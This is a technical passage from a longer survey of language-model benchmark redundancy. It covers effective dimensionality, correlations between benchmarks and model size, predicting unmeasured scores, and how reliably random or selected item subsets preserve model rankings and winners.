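The calculation starts from a matrix with $T$ rows, one per item or benchmark, and $N$ columns, one per model. The first step is to subtract each row's average from that row, which removes differences in difficulty and leaves only differences between models. The second is to compute the matrix's singular values, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ Each belongs to one independent pattern of differences between models, or direction, and its square, written $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$, measures how much of the total variation follows that pattern. Then

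$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \cdots}.$$

Take the train problem and its paraphrase (Q1 and Q2) from the small table in the first section. Models A to D score 1, 0, 1, 0 on both. After subtracting the average, each row is 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, and its squares add up to 1. The rows are identical, so one direction holds all the variation. The squared singular values are 2 and 0, and

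$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{(2+0)^2}{2^2+0^2} = 1.$$

Now replace the paraphrase with the anatomy question (Q4), on which the models score 1, 1, 0, 0. Its centred row is 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, which has zero correlation with the train problem's row. Each row has its own direction, the squared singular values are 1 and 1, and

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{(1+1)^2}{1^2+1^2} = 2.$$

Adding the paraphrase back as a third item changes the squared singular values to 2 and 1 and lowers ED to 9/5 = 1.8, although the test still covers two abilities. ED therefore depends on both the number of abilities and how evenly the items are spread over them. ED is about 2.1 for the five items in the table together. The makers intended to cover three subjects, but the four models have identical results on anatomy and contract law.

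If all $k$ rows vary equally, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\overline{r^2}},$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two different rows. This is the formula for effective sample size with squared correlations in place of plain ones.

ED needs a baseline, because even random results do not reach the highest possible value. With a limited number of models, some rows correlate by chance. If every result were random, ED would be about

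$$\mathrm{ED}_{\text{null}} = \frac{TN}{T+N}.$$

For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 134 AI agents, this is about 106. The actual ED is 7.9.

Scoring answers as right or wrong raises ED, because two items that test the same ability cannot correlate perfectly if one is harder than the other. A tetrachoric correlation reduces this problem. It treats an answer as right when a hidden continuous score reaches a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the hidden scores. This correction lowers ED by about half. The table gives ED with and without the correction for several benchmarks, except the leaderboard, whose six scores are averages and don't need it. BigCodeBench consists of practical programming tasks, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models call software functions correctly.

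| Benchmark or suite | Rows × models | Random baseline | ED | Corrected ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 × 153 | 135 | 28.9 | about 16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 106 | 7.9 | about 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 × 47 | 47 | 6.8 | about 4 |
| BFCL | 1,000 × 109 | 98 | 1.5 | about 1 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 × 4,576 | 6 | 1.7 | n/a |

The uncorrected values can overstate the number of abilities. *BenchScope* tested ED on simulated benchmarks with 500 items, 100 models and between 1 and 20 true abilities. ED ranked the benchmarks almost correctly by number of abilities (Spearman's ρ of 0.98) but overstated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest errors when the true number was small. A simulated benchmark with a single ability could therefore get an ED close to that of SWE-bench Verified. Parallel analysis, which keeps only the directions stronger than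 those in random data, finds four in SWE-bench Verified and nine in BigCodeBench. Only one or two of BigCodeBench's directions reappeared reliably across random halves of the models.

### Categories that measure the same thing

BFCL has 20 categories but an effective dimensionality (ED) of 1.5, and a single direction accounts for 81% of the variation between models. Grouping the categories by how strongly they correlate gives seven groups. One group contains simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, with correlations of up to 0.84.

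The seven groups are compatible with an ED of 1.5 because ED gives little weight to a direction that holds little of the variation. The second direction holds 26% of the variation in BFCL with one row per category, but only 5% with one row per item. Averaging by category removes much of the noise in single items and gives small categories as much weight as large ones. A skill can therefore be real but barely affect the item-level ED if only a few items test it. One of the seven groups is a single category that tests whether a model recognises that no available function fits the request, and its scores correlate negatively with those of most other categories.

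Subject labels are a poor guide to how many abilities a benchmark measures. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects have an average pairwise correlation of 0.95, and maths and physics correlate at 0.99. In BigCodeBench, 100 tasks using a single software library had an ED of about 18, compared with about 19 for 100 tasks using seven libraries. The variety among tasks seems to come from their logic, though the measured features explained only about a tenth of the variation in how strongly tasks correlated.

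### What the overlap does to a leaderboard

The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard have an ED of 1.66 over all 4,576 models, and between 1.49 and 2.20 in seven narrower groups of models. BBH and MMLU-Pro have a Spearman correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the suite's ED by less than 0.02, but removing IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, changes it by 0.30.

Dropping MMLU-Pro leaves the ranking mostly intact, with a Kendall's τ of 0.946 against the original. But there are so many models that about 280,000 of the 10.5 million pairs of models still change order. The leader falls to fourth place and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places, although nine of the top ten stay in the top ten.

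*BenchScope* also tested every set of four benchmarks. The best set, IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro, reaches a τ of 0.943, while the worst reaches 0.764. The best set includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro, the two benchmarks that overlap most, probably because the full average counts their shared ability twice and a subset has to do the same to match it. IFEval, MATH and MuSR, chosen because they overlap little, reach a τ of 0.837 and keep only five of the top ten models. Their lower τ is not a reason to reject them if the goal is to count each ability once.

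The choice of weights affects the top of the ranking most. *BenchScope* tried 10,000 sets of random weights for the six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models reached first place. With weights kept closer to equal, the leader changed in 12%. These changes happen because the benchmarks still disagree and the scores at the top are close. The original leader, for example, is only 441st on MATH. *BenchScope* presents the changes as a consequence of redundancy, but if all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no set of weights could change the leader.

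### Overlap in physical-AI benchmarks

Physical AI covers models that reason about space and objects, often to control robots. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) compared 51 such models on 12 benchmarks, using 405 published scores and running 159 evaluations to fill gaps. The average Spearman correlation between benchmarks was 0.487. One direction accounted for 55% of the variation, which implies an ED of at most about 3. These benchmarks therefore overlap less than the six on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but they are still far from independent.

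Two pairs of benchmarks were near-substitutes. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which test judgments of position, depth and count in images, had a correlation of 0.876. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which test pointing to a place in an image, had a correlation of 0.860. Replacing each pair with its average moved 22 of the 51 models by at least three places in the ranking. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places, and MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine.

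Not all of this movement is due to redundancy, because merging two unrelated pairs would also move some models. The ranking averages raw scores, and the two pointing benchmarks have the most widely spread scores of the 12 (standard deviations of 18 and 20 points, against 6 to 13 for the others). They therefore had more than a proportional influence on the original ranking, and merging them removes much of that influence. Navasardyan and Davtyan do not propose the merged ranking as the correct one.

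The researchers also predicted each benchmark's scores from the other 11, testing each prediction on a model left out of the fit. The share of variation explained ($R^2$) ranged from 0.73 for Where2Place to 0.32 for RealWorldQA, which asks about photographs of everyday scenes. RoboSpatial (0.35) and BLINK (0.38) were also hard to predict. They note that a benchmark can be hard to predict because it measures something distinct or because its scores are noisy.

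RealWorldQA's result does not seem to come from having too few questions. A typical score on its 765 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, while the models' scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, so the choice of questions would account for less than 4% of the variance in scores. Differences in prompts and scoring rules between published sources could add considerably more, but measuring how much would require repeated runs under the same conditions.

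Navasardyan and Davtyan chose a smaller suite by adding benchmarks one at a time. They scored each candidate by how widely it spread the models, multiplied by the share of its variation that the benchmarks already chosen could not explain. Four benchmarks (RefSpatial-Bench, MindCube, VSI-Bench and BLINK) reached 78.5% of the total score for all 12. Where2Place has the second-widest spread, but it came fifth because it overlaps so much with RefSpatial-Bench. The 78.5% is a share of this score, so it does not show how well the four benchmarks preserve the model ranking. Noise also raises the score, because other benchmarks cannot explain it.

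### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If benchmarks overlap enough, an evaluator could run a few and predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested this on 2,604 public scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3% of the possible cells. Their method, BenchPress, first spreads out percentage scores near 0 and 100 and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

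$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x}_m + \bar{x}_b - \bar{x} + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

$\bar{x}_m$ is the average of the model's known scores, $\bar{x}_b$ is the average of the known scores on the benchmark, and $\bar{x}$ is the overall average. The method fits the numbers $u$, which describe the model, and $v$, which describe the benchmark, to the known scores. The researchers write that two numbers largely determine a model's scores, though this formula uses three per model, including the model's average.

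When half of each model's known scores were hidden, the method predicted the hidden half with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with 10 to 11 points for guessing the benchmark's average. It also beat simple averages on two independently collected sets of scores. However, the errors varied so much that intervals around the predictions had to be about 27 points wide to contain 90% of the hidden scores, which is far more than the usual gap between competing models.

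On a typical benchmark, the predicted scores ordered 83.8% of model pairs correctly (a τ of about 0.68). That rose to 92.1% for pairs at least five points apart. The predictions were less reliable at the top, where they identified 72% of the models in the true top tenth.

With five benchmarks measured for each model (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), the median error fell to 3.93 points. This figure is optimistic because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five using the same scores they predicted, and counted every measured score as an error of zero. In a more realistic test, they predicted the scores of 27 models, using only data from models released earlier and five randomly chosen scores from each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, again counting measured scores as errors of zero.

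To see which benchmarks are hard to predict from the others, the researchers found the benchmark most closely correlated with each one. The table lists the five benchmarks for which that correlation was weakest.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMES Safety | Safe behaviour | HumanEval (coding) | 0.62 |
| MRCR v1 | Finding details in long texts | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.68 |
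| HealthBench | Health conversations | GraphWalks (tracing links in long inputs) | −0.79 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Reading documents | GDPval (professional work) | 0.82 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Multi-step function calls | τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.85 |

The other benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.97 with their best match, which suggests high redundancy, but chance makes this median a poor measure of overlap. Some pairs share only five models, and each best match is the highest correlation among as many as 132 candidates. With five shared models, the best of 100 unrelated benchmarks would typically reach about 0.97 by chance. Popular benchmarks have many more models in common, so chance does not explain the whole result. As a warning, Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite GDPval and WideSearch, a test of web-searching agents. Their correlation is 0.99, but they share only five models,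 all of them strong.

BenchPress made larger errors on benchmarks where scores varied widely, where few models had scores, or where no other benchmark correlated strongly. Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category, such as the other maths benchmarks when predicting a maths score, made no detectable difference to the errors. The predictions therefore seem to rely mostly on something that benchmarks in all categories share.

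### From correlation to redundancy

Scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because model size affects them. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the main factor behind Open LLM Leaderboard scores is largely a proxy for a model's number of parameters. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) reports that when Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

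A correlation that comes from model size is still useful for some purposes. If larger models are better at both law and programming, a test of either one will separate a very large model from a very small one. But the same test may not help choose between two models of the same size if one had more training on code.

In the physical-AI audit, Navasardyan and Davtyan measured general ability with nine benchmarks that were not about physical tasks, and removed its effect from the 12 that were. The average correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.250. The correlation between ERQA, a test of reasoning for robots, and EmbSpatial dropped from 0.73 to 0.20. The two near-substitute pairs stayed at about 0.8, which is much better evidence that the benchmarks in each pair test the same specific skills.

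Developers of leading models rarely publish model sizes, so Zhu used release date instead. The data covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which test professional work or tool use. The average correlation was 0.79, and the reported variation implies an ED of about 1.6. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor ($R^2$ of 0.505). Adjusting for date cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain.

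Zhu's study also shows that a suite with one dominant factor can contain further information. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, but three factors predicted the four work-related benchmarks better than a single average did, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 rather than 0.77. The gain is small, and it reversed with tree-based prediction methods, although those fitted the data less well. With 96 configurations, parallel analysis will miss a second ability unless that ability accounts for a sizeable share of the variation.

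Two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a model's position on a single scale of capability predicts its benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis of nearly the same data in which a second component combined strong coding with weak vision and maths, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

The choice of models can reverse the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. Across the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, MATH and MuSR have a correlation of about 0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, it is −0.64. *BenchScope* reports that after adjusting for model size, the correlation is still 0.32 in the full set and −0.63 in the subset. These figures suggest that size is not the main cause of the reversal, although the paper largely attributes it to differences in size. How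 the 188 models were selected or trained probably matters more.

A negative correlation between two benchmarks also limits how well their average can represent them. If the two benchmarks' scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, a weighted average can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with both, which it reaches with equal weights. This maximum is 0.42 for MATH and MuSR in the subset, so their average is a poor summary of either. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, the maximum is 0.99.

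ED also depends on which models are tested. MMLU-Pro's item-level ED is 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 with a different set of 118. When the researchers sorted the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score and computed the suite's ED for 500 models at a time, it was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 among fairly strong ones and 2.52 among the strongest. This differs from the MMBench result in the first section, where skills overlapped most among the weakest models. An evaluator comparing the best models would have less reason to drop a benchmark than the leaderboard-wide ED of 1.66 suggests.

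A correlation that holds in every current group of models may not last. Two abilities can improve together because developers train for both, but a new training method could improve only one. An evaluator who had dropped the benchmark for one of these abilities would not notice that the correlation had weakened. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore claim only that many scores can currently be inferred from others, not that the benchmarks are unnecessary.

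### When low dimensionality is a fault

A benchmark designed to test one ability should have a low ED. MATH has an ED of 1.3 across its seven subjects, which *BenchScope* considers a strength in a focused math test. A similar ED is a problem for BFCL if readers treat its 20 categories as 20 separate skills, or for a leaderboard whose average is meant to reflect broad ability.

A suite's makers can respond by adding a benchmark that ranks models differently. *BenchScope* suggests choosing one that correlates below 0.7 with every existing benchmark, and treating benchmarks that correlate above 0.9 as redundant. These cut-offs are rules of thumb for a particular set of models, and a noisy benchmark easily falls below 0.7. A high ED doesn't prove quality either, since 500 coin flips for each of 134 models would have an ED of about 106, more than three times that of BigCodeBench.

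## How well a random subset keeps the ranking

The most common test for redundancy is to draw a random subset of a benchmark's items, rank the models on it and compare the result with the full ranking. The test needs no estimate of dimensions or of correlations between items. Sampling theory predicts how closely the two rankings should agree, and the prediction has little to do with whether questions repeat one another, so agreement is weak evidence that the remaining items are superfluous.

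### The chance that two models keep their order

Suppose model A beats model B on a benchmark of $N$ items scored right or wrong. On each item, the difference between A's score and B's is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Let $g$ be the average difference, which is the gap between the models' overall scores, and let $q$ be the share of items on which exactly one model is right. The squared difference is 1 on those items and 0 on the rest, so its average is $q$ and the variance of the differences is $q - g^2$.

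On a random subset of $n$ items, the gap between the models averages $g$ over repeated draws, with variance

$$\frac{q - g^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}.$$

The second fraction is the finite-population correction. It shrinks as the subset takes up more of the benchmark, and it reaches zero when the subset is the whole benchmark and has to give the same result. If the gap on the subset is roughly bell-shaped, the chance that A also leads there is about

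$$P \approx \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{\frac{q-g^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

For example, suppose A leads B by 2 points on a benchmark of 12,032 items, the size of MMLU-Pro. The models disagree on 30% of the items, with only A right on 16% and only B right on 14%. The chance that a random subset puts them in the right order is about 55% with ten items and about 80% with 500. The table gives the chance for other gaps, with the same benchmark size and disagreement.

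| Gap on the full benchmark | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 52% | 55% | 57% | 66% | 81% |
| 2 points | 55% | 60% | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 5 points | 61% | 74% | 82% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10 points | 72% | 91% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula in effect counts half of all ties as correct, which matters for very small subsets. In the ten-item example, A leads 43% of the time, B leads 34%, and they tie 23%.

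The number of items needed to rank two models depends on how often they disagree as well as on the gap between their scores, and disagreement varies a lot between pairs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared neighbouring models among the ten best on MMLU-Pro on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The first and second were 1.18 points apart, and the reported figures imply that they disagreed on about 3% of items. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart but disagreed on about 26%. By the formula, 500 random items would order the first pair correctly 94% of the time and the second pair 80% of the time, even though the second pair has the larger gap.

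The value of $q$ also varies among newer models. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models released in the first half of 2026 answered 413 legal research questions. For each neighbouring pair, exactly one model was right on between 12% and 27% of the questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that models with more than 60% accuracy on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of its questions. These figures are upper limits on $q$, since two models can give different wrong answers. The top five systems in *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for routing requests, disagreed on only 3.6% of items on average, but its 322 test items were still too few to separate them reliably because the largest gap among the five was 2.8 points.

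It is also easier for a subset to match the full benchmark's ranking than to show which model is better. Claude Opus 4.8 came first on Legal Research Bench and GPT-5.5 second. Opus passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and failed 39 that GPT-5.5 passed. A random half of the questions would put Opus ahead about 91% of the time, yet Drozdov and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models on all 413 questions (p = 0.17). The half agrees with the full set so often partly because its questions are also in the full set, which would not be true of a new set of questions.

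Large benchmarks have the same problem when scores are close. Kotawala calls a gap between two models resolved if it is at least 2.8 standard errors wide, the size a standard test would detect 80% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than this even with all 12,032 items. If a subset reverses one of those pairs, its ranking differs from the published one, but its order may still be correct.

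### Rank correlation as a measure of redundancy

Zhang and colleagues use random subsets to measure how many of a benchmark's questions are redundant. They draw a given percentage of the items, $A\%$, 100 times and average the correlation between each subset's ranking $R_t$ and the full ranking:

$$\rho(A\%) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100}\mathrm{corr}(R_t, R_{\text{full}}).$$

They treat rankings as nearly identical once the correlation passes 0.95, and regard the items beyond that point as redundant. They applied the measure to 18 vision-language benchmarks, taking the 50 strongest and the 50 weakest models separately. On average, half of the items or fewer were enough to reach 0.95 for both groups, so they concluded that at least 50% were redundant. Ranking the weakest models took fewer items than ranking the strongest. Ranking the strongest models on RealWorldQA took nearly 80% of its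 items, far more than on the other benchmarks examined individually.

Predicting the scores themselves took many more items. In both groups, a subset needed over 90% of the items to explain more than 95% of the variation in full scores ($R^2$ above 0.95). This is probably partly because a random subset can be slightly easier or harder than the full benchmark, which moves every model's score in the same direction. That lowers $R^2$ but doesn't change the ranking.

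The threshold of 0.95 is less strict than it sounds. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a Spearman correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.81. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives the share of pairs in the wrong order as $(1-\tau)/2$. Among 50 models, that would be nearly 120 of the 1,225 pairs.

A more serious problem is that the measure can hardly detect duplication. The chance that a random subset orders models A and B correctly depends only on how many items favour A, how many favour B and how many favour neither. It is the same whether the items that favour A are unrelated questions or copies of one question. Copies make the score a less precise guide to new questions, as the section on effective sample size explained, but comparing a benchmark with part of itself cannot reveal that loss of precision.

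The spread of the models' abilities matters much more. Let $V$ be the variance of true ability across models and $\sigma^2$ the chance variance in one answer. If the items are independent given ability, the correlation between scores on the subset and on the full benchmark is about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V + \sigma^2/N}{V + \sigma^2/n}}.$$

The table shows what share of a 1,000-item benchmark a random subset must include for this correlation to reach 0.95. It assumes $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the value for items that models pass half the time. The last column repeats the calculation for a benchmark with 500 different questions, each appearing twice.

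| Standard deviation of ability | 1,000 different questions | 500 questions, each appearing twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 18% | 18% |
| 5 points | 46% | 44% |
| 2 points | 78% | 72% |

Even if a benchmark's questions were all independent, 82% of them would count as redundant when the models differ widely, but most would look necessary when the models are closely matched. Duplicating every question changes the result by at most six percentage points. A high correlation therefore shows that the benchmark has more precision than it needs to rank these particular models, not that its questions repeat one another.

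Some of the correlation comes from the overlap between the subset and the full set. If all models had the same ability, $V$ would be zero and the rankings would be pure chance, but the formula would still give a correlation of $\sqrt{n/N}$, which is 0.71 for a random half of the questions and 0.95 for a random 90%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between their two groups to capability and conclude that questions are less redundant for stronger models. But a narrower range of scores among the strongest models would produce the same pattern. RealWorldQA's result may have a similar explanation. The benchmark has only 765 questions. If they were all unrelated and the models' abilities had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the subset would need about 80% of them.

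The researchers acknowledge that their values depend on which models they include. They still advise benchmark makers to compute the curve and cut redundant items if it is high. The curve can justify a shorter test for a similar group of models, but it cannot show which items to cut, because it describes random subsets.

### The smallest gap a subset can detect

Testing which comparisons a subset preserves would be more informative. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) group pairs of models by the gap between their full-benchmark scores, in half-point steps. For each group, they count how often the model that leads on the full benchmark also leads on the subset. The minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) is the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time. A subset with an MDAD of 5 points can reliably order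 models 5 points apart, but not 2 points apart.

They tested subsets of MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and GPQA, using Open LLM Leaderboard results from 366 models for MMLU and 470 for the other three. In each of 50 trials, they split the benchmark in half, chose the subset from one half and treated that half as the full benchmark. Methods that select items from past results could use those of 300 source models, and the researchers measured agreement on 50 other models. The comparison included four selection methods, among them Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, and two kinds of random choice. One drew items from the whole benchmark, and the other drew equal numbers from each subtask.

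With ten items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BBH or 6.5 on GPQA. On BBH, every method except Anchor Points needed a gap of almost 15 points. On MMLU, random choice needed a gap of 20 points, compared with 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Random choice did poorly partly because the researchers count a tie as a failure. If two models are 20 points apart and disagree on 40% of items, the better one scores strictly higher on ten random items only 79% of the time.

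Careful selection therefore helps most when the subset is tiny, but even then it can separate only models with fairly different scores. At around 250 items on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, random selection became competitive with the other methods, and every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less. So ranking fairly similar models often takes about 250 items, and at that size there is little reason to prefer a complicated method.

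On GPQA, random choice caught up at 200 items. But GPQA has only 448 questions, and the half that served as the full benchmark had 224, so the subset contained nearly all of them. With 30% disagreement, the formula gives an MDAD of about 1.1 points for 200 items out of 224, and about 3.3 points for 200 items out of a very large benchmark. Most of GPQA's apparent precision at that size therefore comes from the finite-population correction. Yauney and colleagues also tested how well the subsets predicted the order on the other half of each benchmark. The MDAD barely changed on the three larger benchmarks but rose more on GPQA, which fits this explanation.

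The MMLU-Pro results provide a check on the formula. Random subsets had an MDAD of 6.6 points at 50 items and 4.4 points at 100. With 30% disagreement, the formula gives 6.5 and 4.6. With 22% disagreement and ties counted as failures, it gives almost exactly the measured values. Random subsets of 500 items correctly ordered models 2 points apart more than 90% of the time, which would require disagreement of only about 12%. Models with similar scores on this leaderboard probably disagree less than other pairs because many of them are variants of the same base model. An evaluator comparing models from different developers will therefore probably need more items than these results suggest.

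Small subsets are least useful for comparing models of the same size. The researchers compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart, so the subset could not order those pairs correctly 80% of the time. A pair just below the threshold still keeps its order nearly 80% of the time, so this does not mean that half of the pairs were reversed. With 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, which still left 21% of the pairs too close to order reliably.

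Increasing the number of source models from 10 to 50 improved Anchor Points on BBH and GPQA, but otherwise did little. In those other cases, even a slightly larger subset helped more than adding source models.

Other studies have also found random choice hard to beat at keeping the ranking. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) selected 40 tasks, five for each of its eight dimensions, that ranked 24 entries almost as the full set did (τ = 0.95). Random subsets with the same balance across dimensions also kept most of the order, and the careful selection mainly reduced the error in the scores. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) chose items by their Fisher information and did not reliably beat random choice at any subset size. This test was easy, however, because the same fitted model supplied both the full ranking and the item parameters used to score the subsets.

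It is therefore better to compare a shortened benchmark with random subsets of the same size than with a perfect correlation. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) removed items from TruthfulQA that models could answer from surface features, which left 476 of 790. The ranking of 14 models on the remaining items had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with the original ranking. Random subsets of 476 items averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. Much of the apparent change in ranking could have come from having fewer items.

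### What one correlation hides at the top

The expected value of Kendall's τ is the average of $2P - 1$ over all pairs of models, where $P$ is the chance that the subset orders a pair correctly. When models' scores span a wide range, most pairs are far apart in score, so $P$ is close to 1 for most pairs and the average is high. Suppose 50 models are spaced one point apart, neighbours disagree on 30% of items, and the subset has 500 of 12,032 items. The expected τ is about 0.94, but the runner-up still overtakes the leader about a third of the time, and the expected τ among the top five models is only 0.56.

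Adding weak models raises τ even if the subset is no better at separating strong ones. For example, *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compares two rankings of 75 search systems, one based on human judgments and the other on a language model's. The rankings had a τ of 0.89, which fell to 0.84 without the 15 lowest-ranked systems. That works out to conflicting order in about 1% of the roughly 1,000 pairs that included an excluded system, compared with 8% of the remaining pairs.

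Yauney and colleagues' results show the same effect across benchmarks. With ten items, Anchor Points had a τ of 0.73 on BBH and 0.43 on GPQA, but its MDAD was nearly the same on both, at 6 to 6.5 points. The models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BBH and from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so many more pairs of models on BBH had gaps wide enough to detect with ten items.

A subset's ranking can therefore correlate highly with the full ranking even when the top model often changes. *FlavourBench* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026) ranked 27 recent models on 534 cooking tasks, and Grok 4.6 came first with 65.1 points, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 65.0. In 5,000 random subsets of about half the tasks, the median rank correlation with the full order was 0.952, but Grok stayed first in only 46.1% of them. The leader changed much less often in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of 899 items.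 Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first in 94% of random halves, although τ among the top ten was only 0.89. Someone choosing between these two shortened benchmarks by correlation might well pick the one with the less reliable winner.

The number of items needed to identify the winner depends on how far it leads the runner-up. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables, derives a bound on the chance that two independent benchmarks put different models first. If the winner's lead is three times the smallest gap between any two models, the bound guarantees the right winner with one ninth as many test units as the full ranking needs. If the top two models are the closest pair, as they nearly are in FlavourBench, identifying the winner is as hard as getting the whole ranking right.

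### Spending more items on close contenders

The number of items needed to rank two models grows with the inverse square of the gap between their scores, so testing every model on the same number of items is wasteful. If two models disagree on 30% of items, ordering them correctly 95% of the time takes about 80 random items when they are 10 points apart, about 2,000 when they are 2 points apart and about 8,000 when they are 1 point apart.

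In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) built an early method on this principle for HELM. At the time, HELM ranked models on 16 groups of tests, called scenarios, with about 65,000 examples in all. They resampled the results of 37 models to see how the ranking would have changed with other examples or scenarios. A tenth of the examples gave nearly the same ranking, and one in 400 still separated the models into the same small groups. However, neighbouring models often changed places even with all the examples. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation kept the average error below 5%.

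Dropping whole scenarios was much riskier than dropping examples within them. Choosing a different 16 scenarios could easily have changed the ranking and the winner, because models have different strengths and 16 is a small sample. An evaluator on a fixed budget should therefore usually keep every scenario and take fewer examples from each.

Part of the instability came from HELM's scoring rule, which averaged how often a model beat each of the others. Under this rule, adding or removing one model could change the order of the rest, even if every item and answer stayed the same. Suppose model A scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tests and model B scores 12, 12 and 8. B ranks first because it wins two of the three tests. If model C then joins with 9, 9 and 9, it loses to A on every test but beats B on the third, which leaves A and B tied. In the real data, removing a weaker Cohere model reversed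 the order of the top two.

Perlitz and colleagues then proposed Flash-HELM, which tests a new model on 20 examples, then 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all of them. After each round, it estimates the model's rank and how many places that estimate could be off. Testing stops if the model is clearly too low in the ranking to justify more precision. Models below about 20th place need only a rough position, while a possible winner is tested on the full benchmark. On seven models not used to design the method, the ranks stayed within the intended margins, and computation fell by a factor of up to 200.

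Flash-HELM tests higher-ranked models on more examples, but rank is only a rough guide to how close a model's score is to its rivals' scores. A new model far ahead of every rival would still go through the full benchmark, although a few hundred examples could establish its lead. Two models competing for 25th place might get only 20 examples each. This suits a leaderboard whose readers care mostly about the top models, but it works poorly for a developer choosing between two small models far down the list.

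## Methods for choosing a subset and what they preserve

Many researchers have tried to improve on random subsets by choosing the items deliberately. The usual procedure is to choose a small set of items, test a new model on them, and estimate from its answers what it would have scored on the full benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* writes the estimate as a function $f_C$ of the model's results on the chosen items $C$:

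$$f_C\big([s(m,q_i)]_{i \in C}\big) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(m,q_i).$$

Here $s(m,q_i)$ is model $m$'s score on item $i$. The simplest $f_C$ is a plain average over the chosen items, but $f_C$ can also be a weighted average or a regression.

Choosing questions and estimating scores from them are separate decisions, and either can change the ranking. Suppose an evaluator keeps only the original train problem (Q1) and the anatomy question (Q4) from the small table in the first section. Model A passes both, B passes only anatomy, C passes only the train problem, and D passes neither. With a plain average, B and C tie at 50%. If the train problem instead gets a weight of three fifths, because it represents three items in the full set, and anatomy gets two fifths, C scores 60% and B scores 40%. This weighting reproduces the full set's ranking, including the advantage C gained from the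 repeated problem, even though the subset contains no repeats.

### Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and metabench

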